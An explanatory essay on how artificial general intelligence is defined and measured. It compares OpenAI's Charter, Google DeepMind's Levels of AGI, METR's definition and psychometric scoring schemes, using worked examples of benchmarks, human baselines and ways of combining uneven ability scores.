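# How AGI is defined and measured

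## What does it take to make "artificial general intelligence" measurable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a chess program, which does only one. Researchers and companies disagree about how wide the range has to be, which people the system must match and how closely, so a forecast or company announcement about AGI can be right under one definition and wrong under another. Checking such a claim first requires *operationalisation*, which means turning the concept into something observable by setting a rule for what to test, on whom, how to score the results and what counts as passing.

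### From research label to commercial goal

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. He meant systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could reason with general knowledge and stand in for people almost anywhere in industry or the military. His examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He cared only whether such a machine could take over the job, not whether it was conscious. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military", which hides how much it was about labour and war.

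Another group spread the term. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001.) "Strong AI" was already in use, but the philosopher John Searle had given it a separate meaning, concerning whether machines have minds. Goertzel had doubts about "general" too, since every real system is better at some problems than at others.

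The book's definition, as quoted by Burnell and colleagues, called for a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and for the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. It doesn't mention human performance or jobs. The two earliest definitions therefore lead to different tests, since Gubrud's requires checking whether a machine can run the factory and Goertzel's requires checking whether it can learn to solve new problems.

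For some years AGI was a slightly disreputable research interest. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the first AGI workshop, in 2006, showed him how many AI researchers had such ambitions but kept quiet to protect their reputations. An annual conference began in 2008. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes a later period, when business leaders had adopted the term and it had steered trillions of dollars of investment. The term's meaning changed as its users did. According to Science News (2025), in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI once covered anything a person can do, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed this to tasks at a computer, and more recently to most of the *economically valuable* tasks at a computer,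 making the goal easier to reach each time.

New capabilities do not settle a disagreement about what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that when a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, the two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI.

### The choices inside a measure

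*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that the phrase "human-level intelligence" expresses a sociological comparison and defines nothing, because it lacks a standard distribution of tasks, an agreed way of adding abilities together, and a fixed budget of resources. That seems right about the phrase alone, but it does not rule out measurement, as long as whoever builds the measure supplies the missing parts and defends them.

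Measuring AGI starts with choosing tasks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In ARC-AGI, for example, the test-taker studies a few patterns of coloured squares and then completes a new one. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of tasks. The first is psychology, which offers a short list of cognitive abilities, though nobody has yet shown that an AI system's score on them carries over to practical work. The second is catalogues of practical skills, which are easier for a user to interpret but unwieldy. The American O*NET database has 232 work activities, and the European ESCO has about 14,000 skills. The third is records of what people already do with AI, which are closest to economic value but lag behind the technology. Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology and use ten faculties,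 including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They want the test items kept private, because a system trained on the answers may score well without general ability.

The same choice includes whether AGI must be able to do physical work. Gubrud's examples of the mine and the aeroplane would require it, or at least control of machinery. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the Levels of AGI framework, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2023, treats physical ability as making a system more general but not as a precondition for AGI.

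A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the machine. Morris and colleagues, for example, use the average human score of 64.2 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the machine. Morris and colleagues prefer a comparison with experts when safety or economic consequences are at issue. The typical adult cannot write software, so outperforming that adult is little evidence of how a machine would affect programmers' jobs.

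After choosing a comparison group, one must still choose the level of performance required. Burnell and colleagues describe two profiles, one in which a system beats the median person in all ten faculties and another in which it reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. Either could serve as a *threshold*, which a system either meets or does not. An *indicator* is a quantity that people track over time, such as the number of the ten faculties in which the best available system beats the median adult. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that *Levels of AGI* treats generality as a yes-or-no property, and they proposed five degrees of it.

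Thresholds based on a single benchmark become less useful over time because benchmarks saturate. A benchmark is *saturated* when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems, as when three rivals all score between 97 and 98 percent. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

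To make AGI measurable, a definition must specify how much human help the system may have. A program that drafts a contract while a lawyer corrects every clause has shown less ability than one that delivers the contract alone. Researchers who survey experts often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which means machines that do every task without human aid. But banning all help may be the wrong standard, since Levels of AGI includes knowing when to ask a person for clarification among the abilities a general system needs.

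Survey designers also require the machines to be cheaper than human workers, so cost can affect whether a system qualifies. When OpenAI's model o3 made its large advance on ARC-AGI, each puzzle cost about $30 in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Science News. Those prices are now out of date, but they illustrate a continuing problem, since a machine may be able to do a task only at a price nobody would pay. Speed also affects the result. Burnell and colleagues compare a system that books a flight in one minute with one that takes six hours.

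Finally, the tester has to decide what counts as "the system". A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. With web search, for example, a model can look up a historical date that it would otherwise have to remember. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people use. They admit that, awkwardly, the intelligence credited to a model then depends on what engineers have built around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Giving the human sample the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but a test taken with web search still measures searching rather than memory.

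### Uneven abilities, and how to add them up

All of this matters more because AI systems have a *jagged profile*, with ability far above the human level on some tasks and far below it on others. For example, models that answered doctoral-level science questions miscounted the r's in "strawberry". The name goes back to a 2023 field experiment in which AI greatly improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) takes this experiment as its most direct evidence. An average score hides this unevenness, so a user who knows that a model is right nine times in ten still cannot tell which requests it will get wrong.

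Morris and colleagues measure how unevenly a model performs across tasks. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human mean μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, so that z = (x − μ) / σ. They clip z at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that one extremely high score doesn't dominate the result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores +1.99 in competition mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores, here 1.50 around a mean of 0.49. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, is stronger on average and more even, with a mean of 1.38 and an index of 0.91.

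Morris and colleagues offer this only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to do much more. They also use different baselines, describing the mathematics group as expert and the visual-reasoning group simply as human, so the two scores are relative to different kinds of people. An index of zero does not show that a system is good, since a system equally bad at everything would also score zero.

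Turning a profile into a verdict on AGI requires one more rule, for combining the scores. For example, a hypothetical system might attempt five hypothetical tasks, scored on a scale where the median adult gets 100.

| Task | System's score |
|---|---|
| Write a working computer program | 180 |
| Solve a set of mathematics problems | 170 |
| Summarise a long contract | 160 |
| Settle a quarrel between two colleagues | 90 |
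| Recall instructions from a month ago | 40 |
| **Average** | **128** |
| **Minimum** | **40** |

This system easily qualifies as AGI if AGI means an average score of at least 100, but it falls far short if AGI means at least 100 on every task. Capping each score at 100, so that strength in programming cannot make up for a bad memory, lowers the average to 86, and the system no longer qualifies under either definition. Now suppose that its developer raises the programming score from 180 to 260 and changes nothing else. The uncapped average rises to 144 while the minimum stays at 40, so the system has made rapid progress by the first measure and none by the second.

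The minimum score matters because, according to Burnell and colleagues, a system with a significant weakness in even one of their ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. A month-long coding project, for example, requires remembering the instructions from the first day, however good the code is. But at least half of all adults would also fail a test that required the median in every faculty, because half are below the median in memory alone. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would pass.

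That objection is serious but not decisive, because people with different weaknesses can cover for each other, whereas copies of one model all share the same gap. The minimum score is therefore a sensible test of the claim that machines could do without people altogether. Where people still handle the tasks that machines do badly, an average is more informative, preferably one weighted by the value of each task.

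### From a test score to an economic effect

"Progress toward AGI" can refer to test performance, the ability to do real work, actual use, or the effect on the economy. Even a well-built test measures only the first. For a model that does legal work, these would be passing the bar exam, writing a brief that a court would accept, being used in most law firms, and changing how many hours of lawyers' time the country pays for. Success at any one of these does not guarantee the next.

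Professional exam questions are self-contained and have known answers, but a working lawyer has to find out what the problem is, whether it has a solution, and when to give up. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Science News in 2025 that the benchmark results companies report reveal little about real-world capability, though they are reasonable for comparing one model with another. At that time, models that did well on professional exams still routinely fabricated material in legal briefs. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues insist that cognitive tests cannot replace end-to-end trials on the actual workflow.

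A system that can do the work may still go unused, because it costs too much or because no firm will take responsibility for its mistakes. People may also widely use a system before it can do the work. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, years before anyone could trust such a system with a brief.

Wide use, in turn, can take a long time to appear in economic statistics. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, according to the economic history that Sarma and colleagues cite. Language models drafted most of their report, and the human team checked its claims and citations. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once and a capable enough system might help deploy itself. Still, a lag between adoption and measurable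 economic effects means that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

AI could also affect the economy without being AGI. A system that only reviewed contracts, at a tenth of a lawyer's price, would not meet any definition of general intelligence, but it could still reduce the hours that law firms bill.

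## Which people, tasks and levels do the main definitions require?

Four of the best-known definitions of AGI concern what a system can do. OpenAI's requires it to outperform people in most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's requires it to match skilled adults in most mental tasks, and METR's requires it to automate nearly all desk work to an expert standard. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argue that breadth is enough, and that the chatbots of 2023 already had it. Other definitions are based on psychological tests, on how efficiently a system learns, or, as with "transformative AI", on how much it changes society.

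### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI did not list the work, specify the humans, describe a test or say who would decide whether a system met the definition. It also promised in the Charter to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody can estimate that chance without knowing what would count as AGI.

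OpenAI has also defined AGI, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. Sarma and colleagues at RAND use a definition close to the Charter's, but they accept work "at or above" human level and don't require autonomous goal-pursuit. A system that exactly equalled human workers would therefore be AGI under RAND's definition but not under the Charter's.

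The word "most" also needs a unit. In a hypothetical economy of ten people, four are analysts, who earn $60 an hour and spend 36 hours a week at a screen and 4 with clients. The other six are carers, who earn $20 an hour and spend 4 hours a week on records and 36 on physical care. An AI system outperforms these workers only at the screen work and the records.

| Unit | The system's share | More than half? |
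|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 2 of 4 | No |
| Hours | 168 of 400 (42%) | No |
| Whole jobs | 0 of 10 | No |
| Wages | $9,120 of $14,400 (63%) | Yes |

This system qualifies as AGI only under the count by wages. The count by tasks is the least stable of the four, because listing washing, feeding and lifting as separate tasks lowers the system's share from a half to a third.

The share of economically valuable work that a system can do also depends on which economy is used to measure it. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture. Machines now do most of that work, but it would be absurd to say that farm machinery performs most of the economically valuable work in England today. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (ParrotRobot, 2025), a pseudonymous engineer's posts on the forum LessWrong, uses this example to complain about the Charter's vagueness. Once machines do a kind of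 work, it becomes cheap, and people move into other work that makes up more of the economy's value. In the ten-person economy, suppose the price of everything the system does falls by 95 percent and nothing else changes. Its work is then worth $456 out of $5,736, so its share falls from 63 percent to 8 percent, although the system is as capable as before.

ParrotRobot would count after the economy has adjusted, so that AI qualifies only if it does more than half of the valuable work in the new economy, with labour income far below half of GDP. Another user, robo, replied that this could hide an enormous change. Someone in 1800 who asked how much of the 2025 economy was mechanised farming would be told a tiny share, similar to that of top hats, and might conclude that neither would matter. ParrotRobot answered that people whose jobs machines still couldn't do would not say that AGI had arrived,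 and that counting by today's economy would let fifty years of gradual progress in ordinary software add up to AGI.

Both readings are coherent. Counting work in today's economy shows how much of it machines could take over, while counting it after the economy adjusts shows whether people have found other work that machines cannot do. The first seems better for the Charter's purpose, because OpenAI promised to act as early as two years before AGI exists, when nobody can yet observe the adjusted economy.

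### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, had two objections to the economic definition. Some abilities that take intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price, and even a capable system creates no economic value until somebody deploys it. Their framework therefore rates what a system could do, on two axes: performance (how well it does a task, compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well).

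| Performance level | Standard | Narrow systems (a defined task or set of tasks) | General systems (a wide range of non-physical tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | People doing small tasks through a computer service, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
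| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best language models at short essays and simple coding | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The game-players Deep Blue and AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

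The example systems date from 2023. A revision in September 2025 renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the systems at the same levels. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the general level that best fits most earlier ideas of AGI.

"Skilled adults" here means adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that is everyone who is literate and fluent in the language. For surgery, it would presumably be surgeons, so the bar is much higher for rare skills. Google DeepMind has since used other comparison groups. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) equates Competent AGI with the median human on most cognitive tasks and drops the word "skilled". A system that wrote simple working programs, for example, would beat the median adult but might still lose to the median programmer. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults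 with an upper-secondary education. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe are co-authors of all three papers.

Genewein and colleagues also point out that any human standard changes over time, because people become more capable as their tools and education improve. They fix their own standard at roughly the performance of today's median individual.

On the generality axis, the required tasks include learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help and understanding what other people think. Morris and colleagues decline to set the share of tasks that a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high and below 100 percent, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. *The Relativity of AGI* similarly notes that people routinely fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. Morris and colleagues also write that to show a system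 is not AGI at some level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. By that test, a few missing abilities disqualify a system, even though it might still pass the required share of tasks. A benchmark could settle how many gaps are too many, but the framework doesn't include one. Morris and colleagues describe a future "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks.

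Autonomy has a scale of its own, which describes how people and AI divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Systems likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | None |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI |
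| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works on its own | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence |

Autonomy has a separate scale because it depends partly on how people choose to use a system. A hospital might own a system that can diagnose alone but still have doctors make every diagnosis, using the system as a consultant. Such a system could be AGI in Google DeepMind's sense without ever acting by itself. The Charter, by contrast, requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

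### Is breadth enough?

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that AI had already passed the important threshold. Earlier AI systems did the tasks their engineers had planned for, such as playing chess or diagnosing infections. Language models could discuss almost any topic, switch between many tasks and dozens of languages, work with images and other media as well as text, and take on a new task from a description or a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare them with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

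Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the models invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong, but they considered these faults in performance, which is separate from generality. Agüera y Arcas repeated the point to Musser in September 2026, saying that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate.

Morris and colleagues accept that generality is crucial but reply that a system must also be reliably correct. They classify the models in question as Emerging AGI. Gary Marcus also rejected the claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). His own definition, as Morris and colleagues quote it, includes reliability comparable to a human's. Later defenders of the claim include four researchers who argued in a *Nature* commentary that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable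 standards", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

Much of this dispute, like the one over "sparks" of AGI, is about the meaning of a word. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a good case that something important changed when one program could attempt almost anything. Their definition is less useful to someone who wants to know when machines will do people's jobs, because it can apply years before anyone could trust a machine with a job. The range of tasks they claim is also limited to information tasks that people can pose and answer in ordinary language and whose results somebody can quantify, which leaves out much of what a manager does.

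### Where the systems of 2026 fall

Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1. They rated these systems Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. The 2025 revision kept this assessment with its original date of September 2023, so it doesn't cover newer models.

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, applied the levels to the systems of early 2026 and concluded that they still fell short of Competent AGI. By then they were superhuman at reading and recalling text, and expert at coding tasks of several hours and at mathematical and scientific questions with known answers. But he judged them worse than almost all humans at several other things:

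- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as hiring a contractor to decorate a bathroom;
- visual navigation, including some simple use of websites;
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat them;
- learning from experience over more than about a week, and knowing how confident to be in a statement.

Some people reply that AI models already have the raw intelligence and only need a better harness. Todd answers that some of the gaps seem to be in raw skill, and that even if a better harness would be enough, AGI won't exist until someone builds that harness.

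His list consists of judgements, without scores or a human baseline, and parts of it are out of date. The newest model he names is GPT-5.4, which came before GPT-6 Astra. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, so "a couple of days" is too low a limit for at least some software work. That doesn't mean that AI could manage the bathroom, because the old program shows what the new one should do, whereas a decorator may turn up late or dispute the bill. In a version of their paper that cites work from as late as November 2026, Genewein and colleagues still describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

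If Todd is right that almost everyone does better than the systems of 2026 at the tasks on his list, it hardly matters whether the comparison is with skilled adults or with all adults. Whether those systems qualify as Competent AGI then depends on what share of tasks "most cognitive tasks" requires. If "most" means just over half, someone could reasonably argue that they qualify. If it means a very high percentage, as Morris and colleagues expect, gaps as wide as these would probably rule them out.

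### METR's expert standard

METR's *AGI*, a short briefing on definitions and impacts, defines the term as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last for months. This is a working definition for one document, and METR does not specify which experts. It is much stricter than Competent AGI because it requires expert rather than median performance, and whole projects as well as separate tasks. Like Google DeepMind's definition, it concerns ability rather than effects. METR leaves open whether AGI would lower wages or cause mass unemployment, which would depend partly on how widely firms adopted it.

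Long projects are a separate difficulty because errors accumulate. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance each hour of making a mistake it never recovers from. It will finish an eight-hour task 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸), but a 500-hour project, about three months of full-time work, less than 1 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). People often do better because their chance of failure falls as they work. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this partly to learning during the task and partly to *metacognition*, the monitoring of one's own work, as when a student studies harder after getting a D halfway through a course. A machine without metacognition could do each day's work better than an expert and still fail to finish the project.

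| | OpenAI's Charter | Levels of AGI (Competent AGI) | METR | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | "Humans", with no further detail | Adults who have the relevant skill | Experts | No comparison group |
| **Tasks** | Most economically valuable work | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones | The vast majority of non-physical work, including months-long projects | Almost any information task that people can put into words and score |
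| **Level** | Better than humans | 50th percentile or above | Expert | Competent, with many errors allowed |
| **Autonomy** | High | On a separate scale | Enough to automate the work | Not part of the definition |
| **Physical work** | Not mentioned | Adds generality but is optional | Outside the definition | Optional |
| **Who decides** | Nobody named | A future benchmark, open to many organisations | Nobody named | Nobody named; they prefer a scorecard to a yes-or-no verdict |

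The Charter does not specify whether physical work counts, which matters a great deal because nursing, building and cooking are all economically valuable. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include robots, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. But OpenAI wrote the Charter in 2018, so the later closure is weak evidence of what it meant then.

### Why the dates come apart

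Because AI improves unevenly, the choice of tasks can change the date of AGI by many years. Suppose that AI reaches the level of the median skilled adult in programming in year 1, writing in year 2, data analysis in year 3, running long projects in year 8 and manual work in year 15. Someone who requires most of these five abilities would date AGI to year 3, someone who requires all the mental ones to year 8, and someone who requires every task, as survey researchers do when they ask about high-level machine intelligence, to year 15.

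Even the order in which a system meets the definitions can change. Morris and colleagues match the Charter's definition to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent. But the AI system in the ten-person economy outperformed people at work that earned 63 percent of all wages, while it could neither care for a patient nor handle a client. Counted by wages, it would meet the Charter's definition, but it could still fail to be Competent AGI. Price can also change the order. Todd takes the Charter to mean that an employer would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. Many employers would prefer a system at the 60th percentile if it cost a tenth as much as one of their staff.

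A system's strengths can hide its weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores AI on ten areas of human cognition, calls this "capability contortions". For example, a model with poor long-term memory might reread all its notes before each step. It could then pass a test based on finished work before it could pass a test of memory itself.

Todd would prefer people to name the specific ability they mean, such as automating coding, automating AI research, or doing most remote work as cheaply as a skilled person. Someone predicting that coding will be automated by a given year then doesn't need to consider whether the same system can fly a drone. Some forecasts would still differ even if everyone agreed on terms. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI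 will arrive.

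## Can AGI be scored with tests of human cognitive ability?

Neither OpenAI's Charter nor *Levels of AGI* includes a test. Psychologists have been testing human mental abilities for more than a century, and two groups have tried to base a measure of AGI on that work. *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, introduced a score out of 100. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published a plan for a ten-part profile.

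### From intelligence tests to an AGI score

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use a statistical method called *factor analysis* to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain which scores rise and fall together. If people with large vocabularies usually know a lot of history but aren't especially quick at matching symbols, factor analysis would group vocabulary and history under one ability and put symbol-matching under another.

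The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model summarises decades of this work in three layers. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and visual processing are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities are at the bottom. The psychologist Kevin McGrew lists 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the CHC model, at least implicitly.

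Hendrycks, McGrew and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They leave out smell, touch and bodily movement and group most of the other abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each.

| Domain | Examples of what a system must do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in school science exams | 8 | 9 |
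| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
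| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; say which note is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The points within each domain are split among narrower abilities. Science, for example, is worth 2 of the 10 points for general knowledge. A system can earn both by getting the top mark on American high-school Advanced Placement exams in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology). An essay mark of 4 out of 6 on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, is enough for all 3 writing points. In both cases the grader must also check that the system hasn't memorised the answers.

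These demanding pass marks are used in place of a human baseline. The top Advanced Placement mark often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who took the exam. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies, so many graduates would probably not qualify as "a well-educated adult" in this sense. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that existing measures lack robust comparisons with human performance.

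The score also depends on who does the grading. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, with example questions, and let graders use the best tests available at the time, so a company can't reach 100 just by training a model on one fixed set of questions. But they accept that two careful graders could give the same model different scores.

### What long-term memory contributed

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing, and 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. None came from long-term memory. Both models scored zero for storage because neither could retain new information from one day to the next unless someone supplied it again. For retrieval, both earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding *hallucinations*, or made-up statements. Long-term memory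 accounts for 16 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked.

It has this much influence partly because Hendrycks and colleagues made storage and retrieval two separate domains, whereas McGrew's list has them as one broad ability. If they counted as one domain out of nine, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 61 percent without any change in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings would be reasonable too. (The first version of their paper gave GPT-5 58 percent.)

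These results cover only models from 2023 and 2025. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, uses the original scores. No score for a 2026 model seems to be public, so it would be a mistake to quote 57 percent as AI's current progress toward AGI.

### When an average hides a gap

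An AI system could score 90 percent and still be unable to store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, compare the result to amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging the scores at all. Averaging assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, but people use working memory to reason and long-term memory to learn, so a severe weakness in one ability can limit the others.

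Fourati's alternative uses the *generalised mean*. For ten domain scores s₁ to s₁₀, each out of 100, it is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

p sets how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can bring close to zero. As p decreases without limit, M(p) approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati's *coherence score* is the average of M(p) over all p from −1 to 1.

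Suppose that system A scores 80 in nine domains and 1 in long-term memory storage, while system B scores 72 in all ten.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary average) | 72 | 72 |
| p = 0.5 | 66 | 72 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 52 | 72 |
| p = −0.5 | 25 | 72 |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 9 | 72 |
| **Coherence score** | **46** | **72** |

The two systems have the same ordinary average, but A's coherence score is far lower. When Fourati applied the method to the published domain scores, GPT-4's score fell from 27 to 7 percent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24 percent. Fourati thinks even 24 percent is too high, because each domain score is itself an average. For instance, GPT-5's 6 out of 10 for auditory processing combines full marks for recognising speech with zero for rhythm and musical judgement.

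The objection to averaging is sound, but the score of 24 depends heavily on how one zero is handled. A zero on any ability would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 scores zero only on memory storage. By Fourati's formula, giving it 1 out of 100 there would raise its coherence score from 24 to about 36, while its ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a point. Raising storage to 30, as Fourati does for a hypothetical "GPT-6", would raise the coherence score to roughly 55. The data aren't precise enough for a measure this sensitive, since Hendrycks and colleagues report whole points and describe current models' storage as "near 0%".

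Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24 percent than to 58. This is weak support because the percentages are on unrelated scales, and an easier set of puzzles would have made the ordinary average look like the better match.

### Google DeepMind's profile

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of averaging across faculties by giving no overall score. They also divide up the mind differently, using neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing. Eight of their ten faculties are basic:

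- perception;
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition;
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. General knowledge is a whole domain for Hendrycks and colleagues but part of memory here. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware, but they still want testers to measure it.

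The result for each faculty would be the percentage of the human sample (adults with at least an upper-secondary education) that the system outperforms. A system might outperform 95 percent of the sample at reasoning and 20 percent at social cognition. The tasks would be *held out*, or private, and an independent body would check the tasks and the results. Each faculty would need several kinds of task, because a question's format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. Testers would also report the uncertainty of each estimate, since a model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

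Much of this testing is not yet possible. Burnell and colleagues find useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are public, and in March 2026 the researchers were still working with academics on private tests. The three profiles they published were of hypothetical systems. Their framework is a better plan than the Hendrycks score for comparing machines with people, but the Hendrycks score has already been used to test real models.

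The two groups would also treat some systems differently. Suppose an AI system writes notes on each conversation to a file and searches the file a week later. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism, and would test this one with its built-in tools, so it could do well on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the notes a "capability contortion", their term for a workaround for a missing ability. They object that searching a database doesn't replace learning from experience, and that rereading long records takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. Someone deciding whether to use the system should care mainly about whether the notes work, but how it remembers matters more for predicting where it will fail.

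### Do human abilities form the right dimensions for machines?

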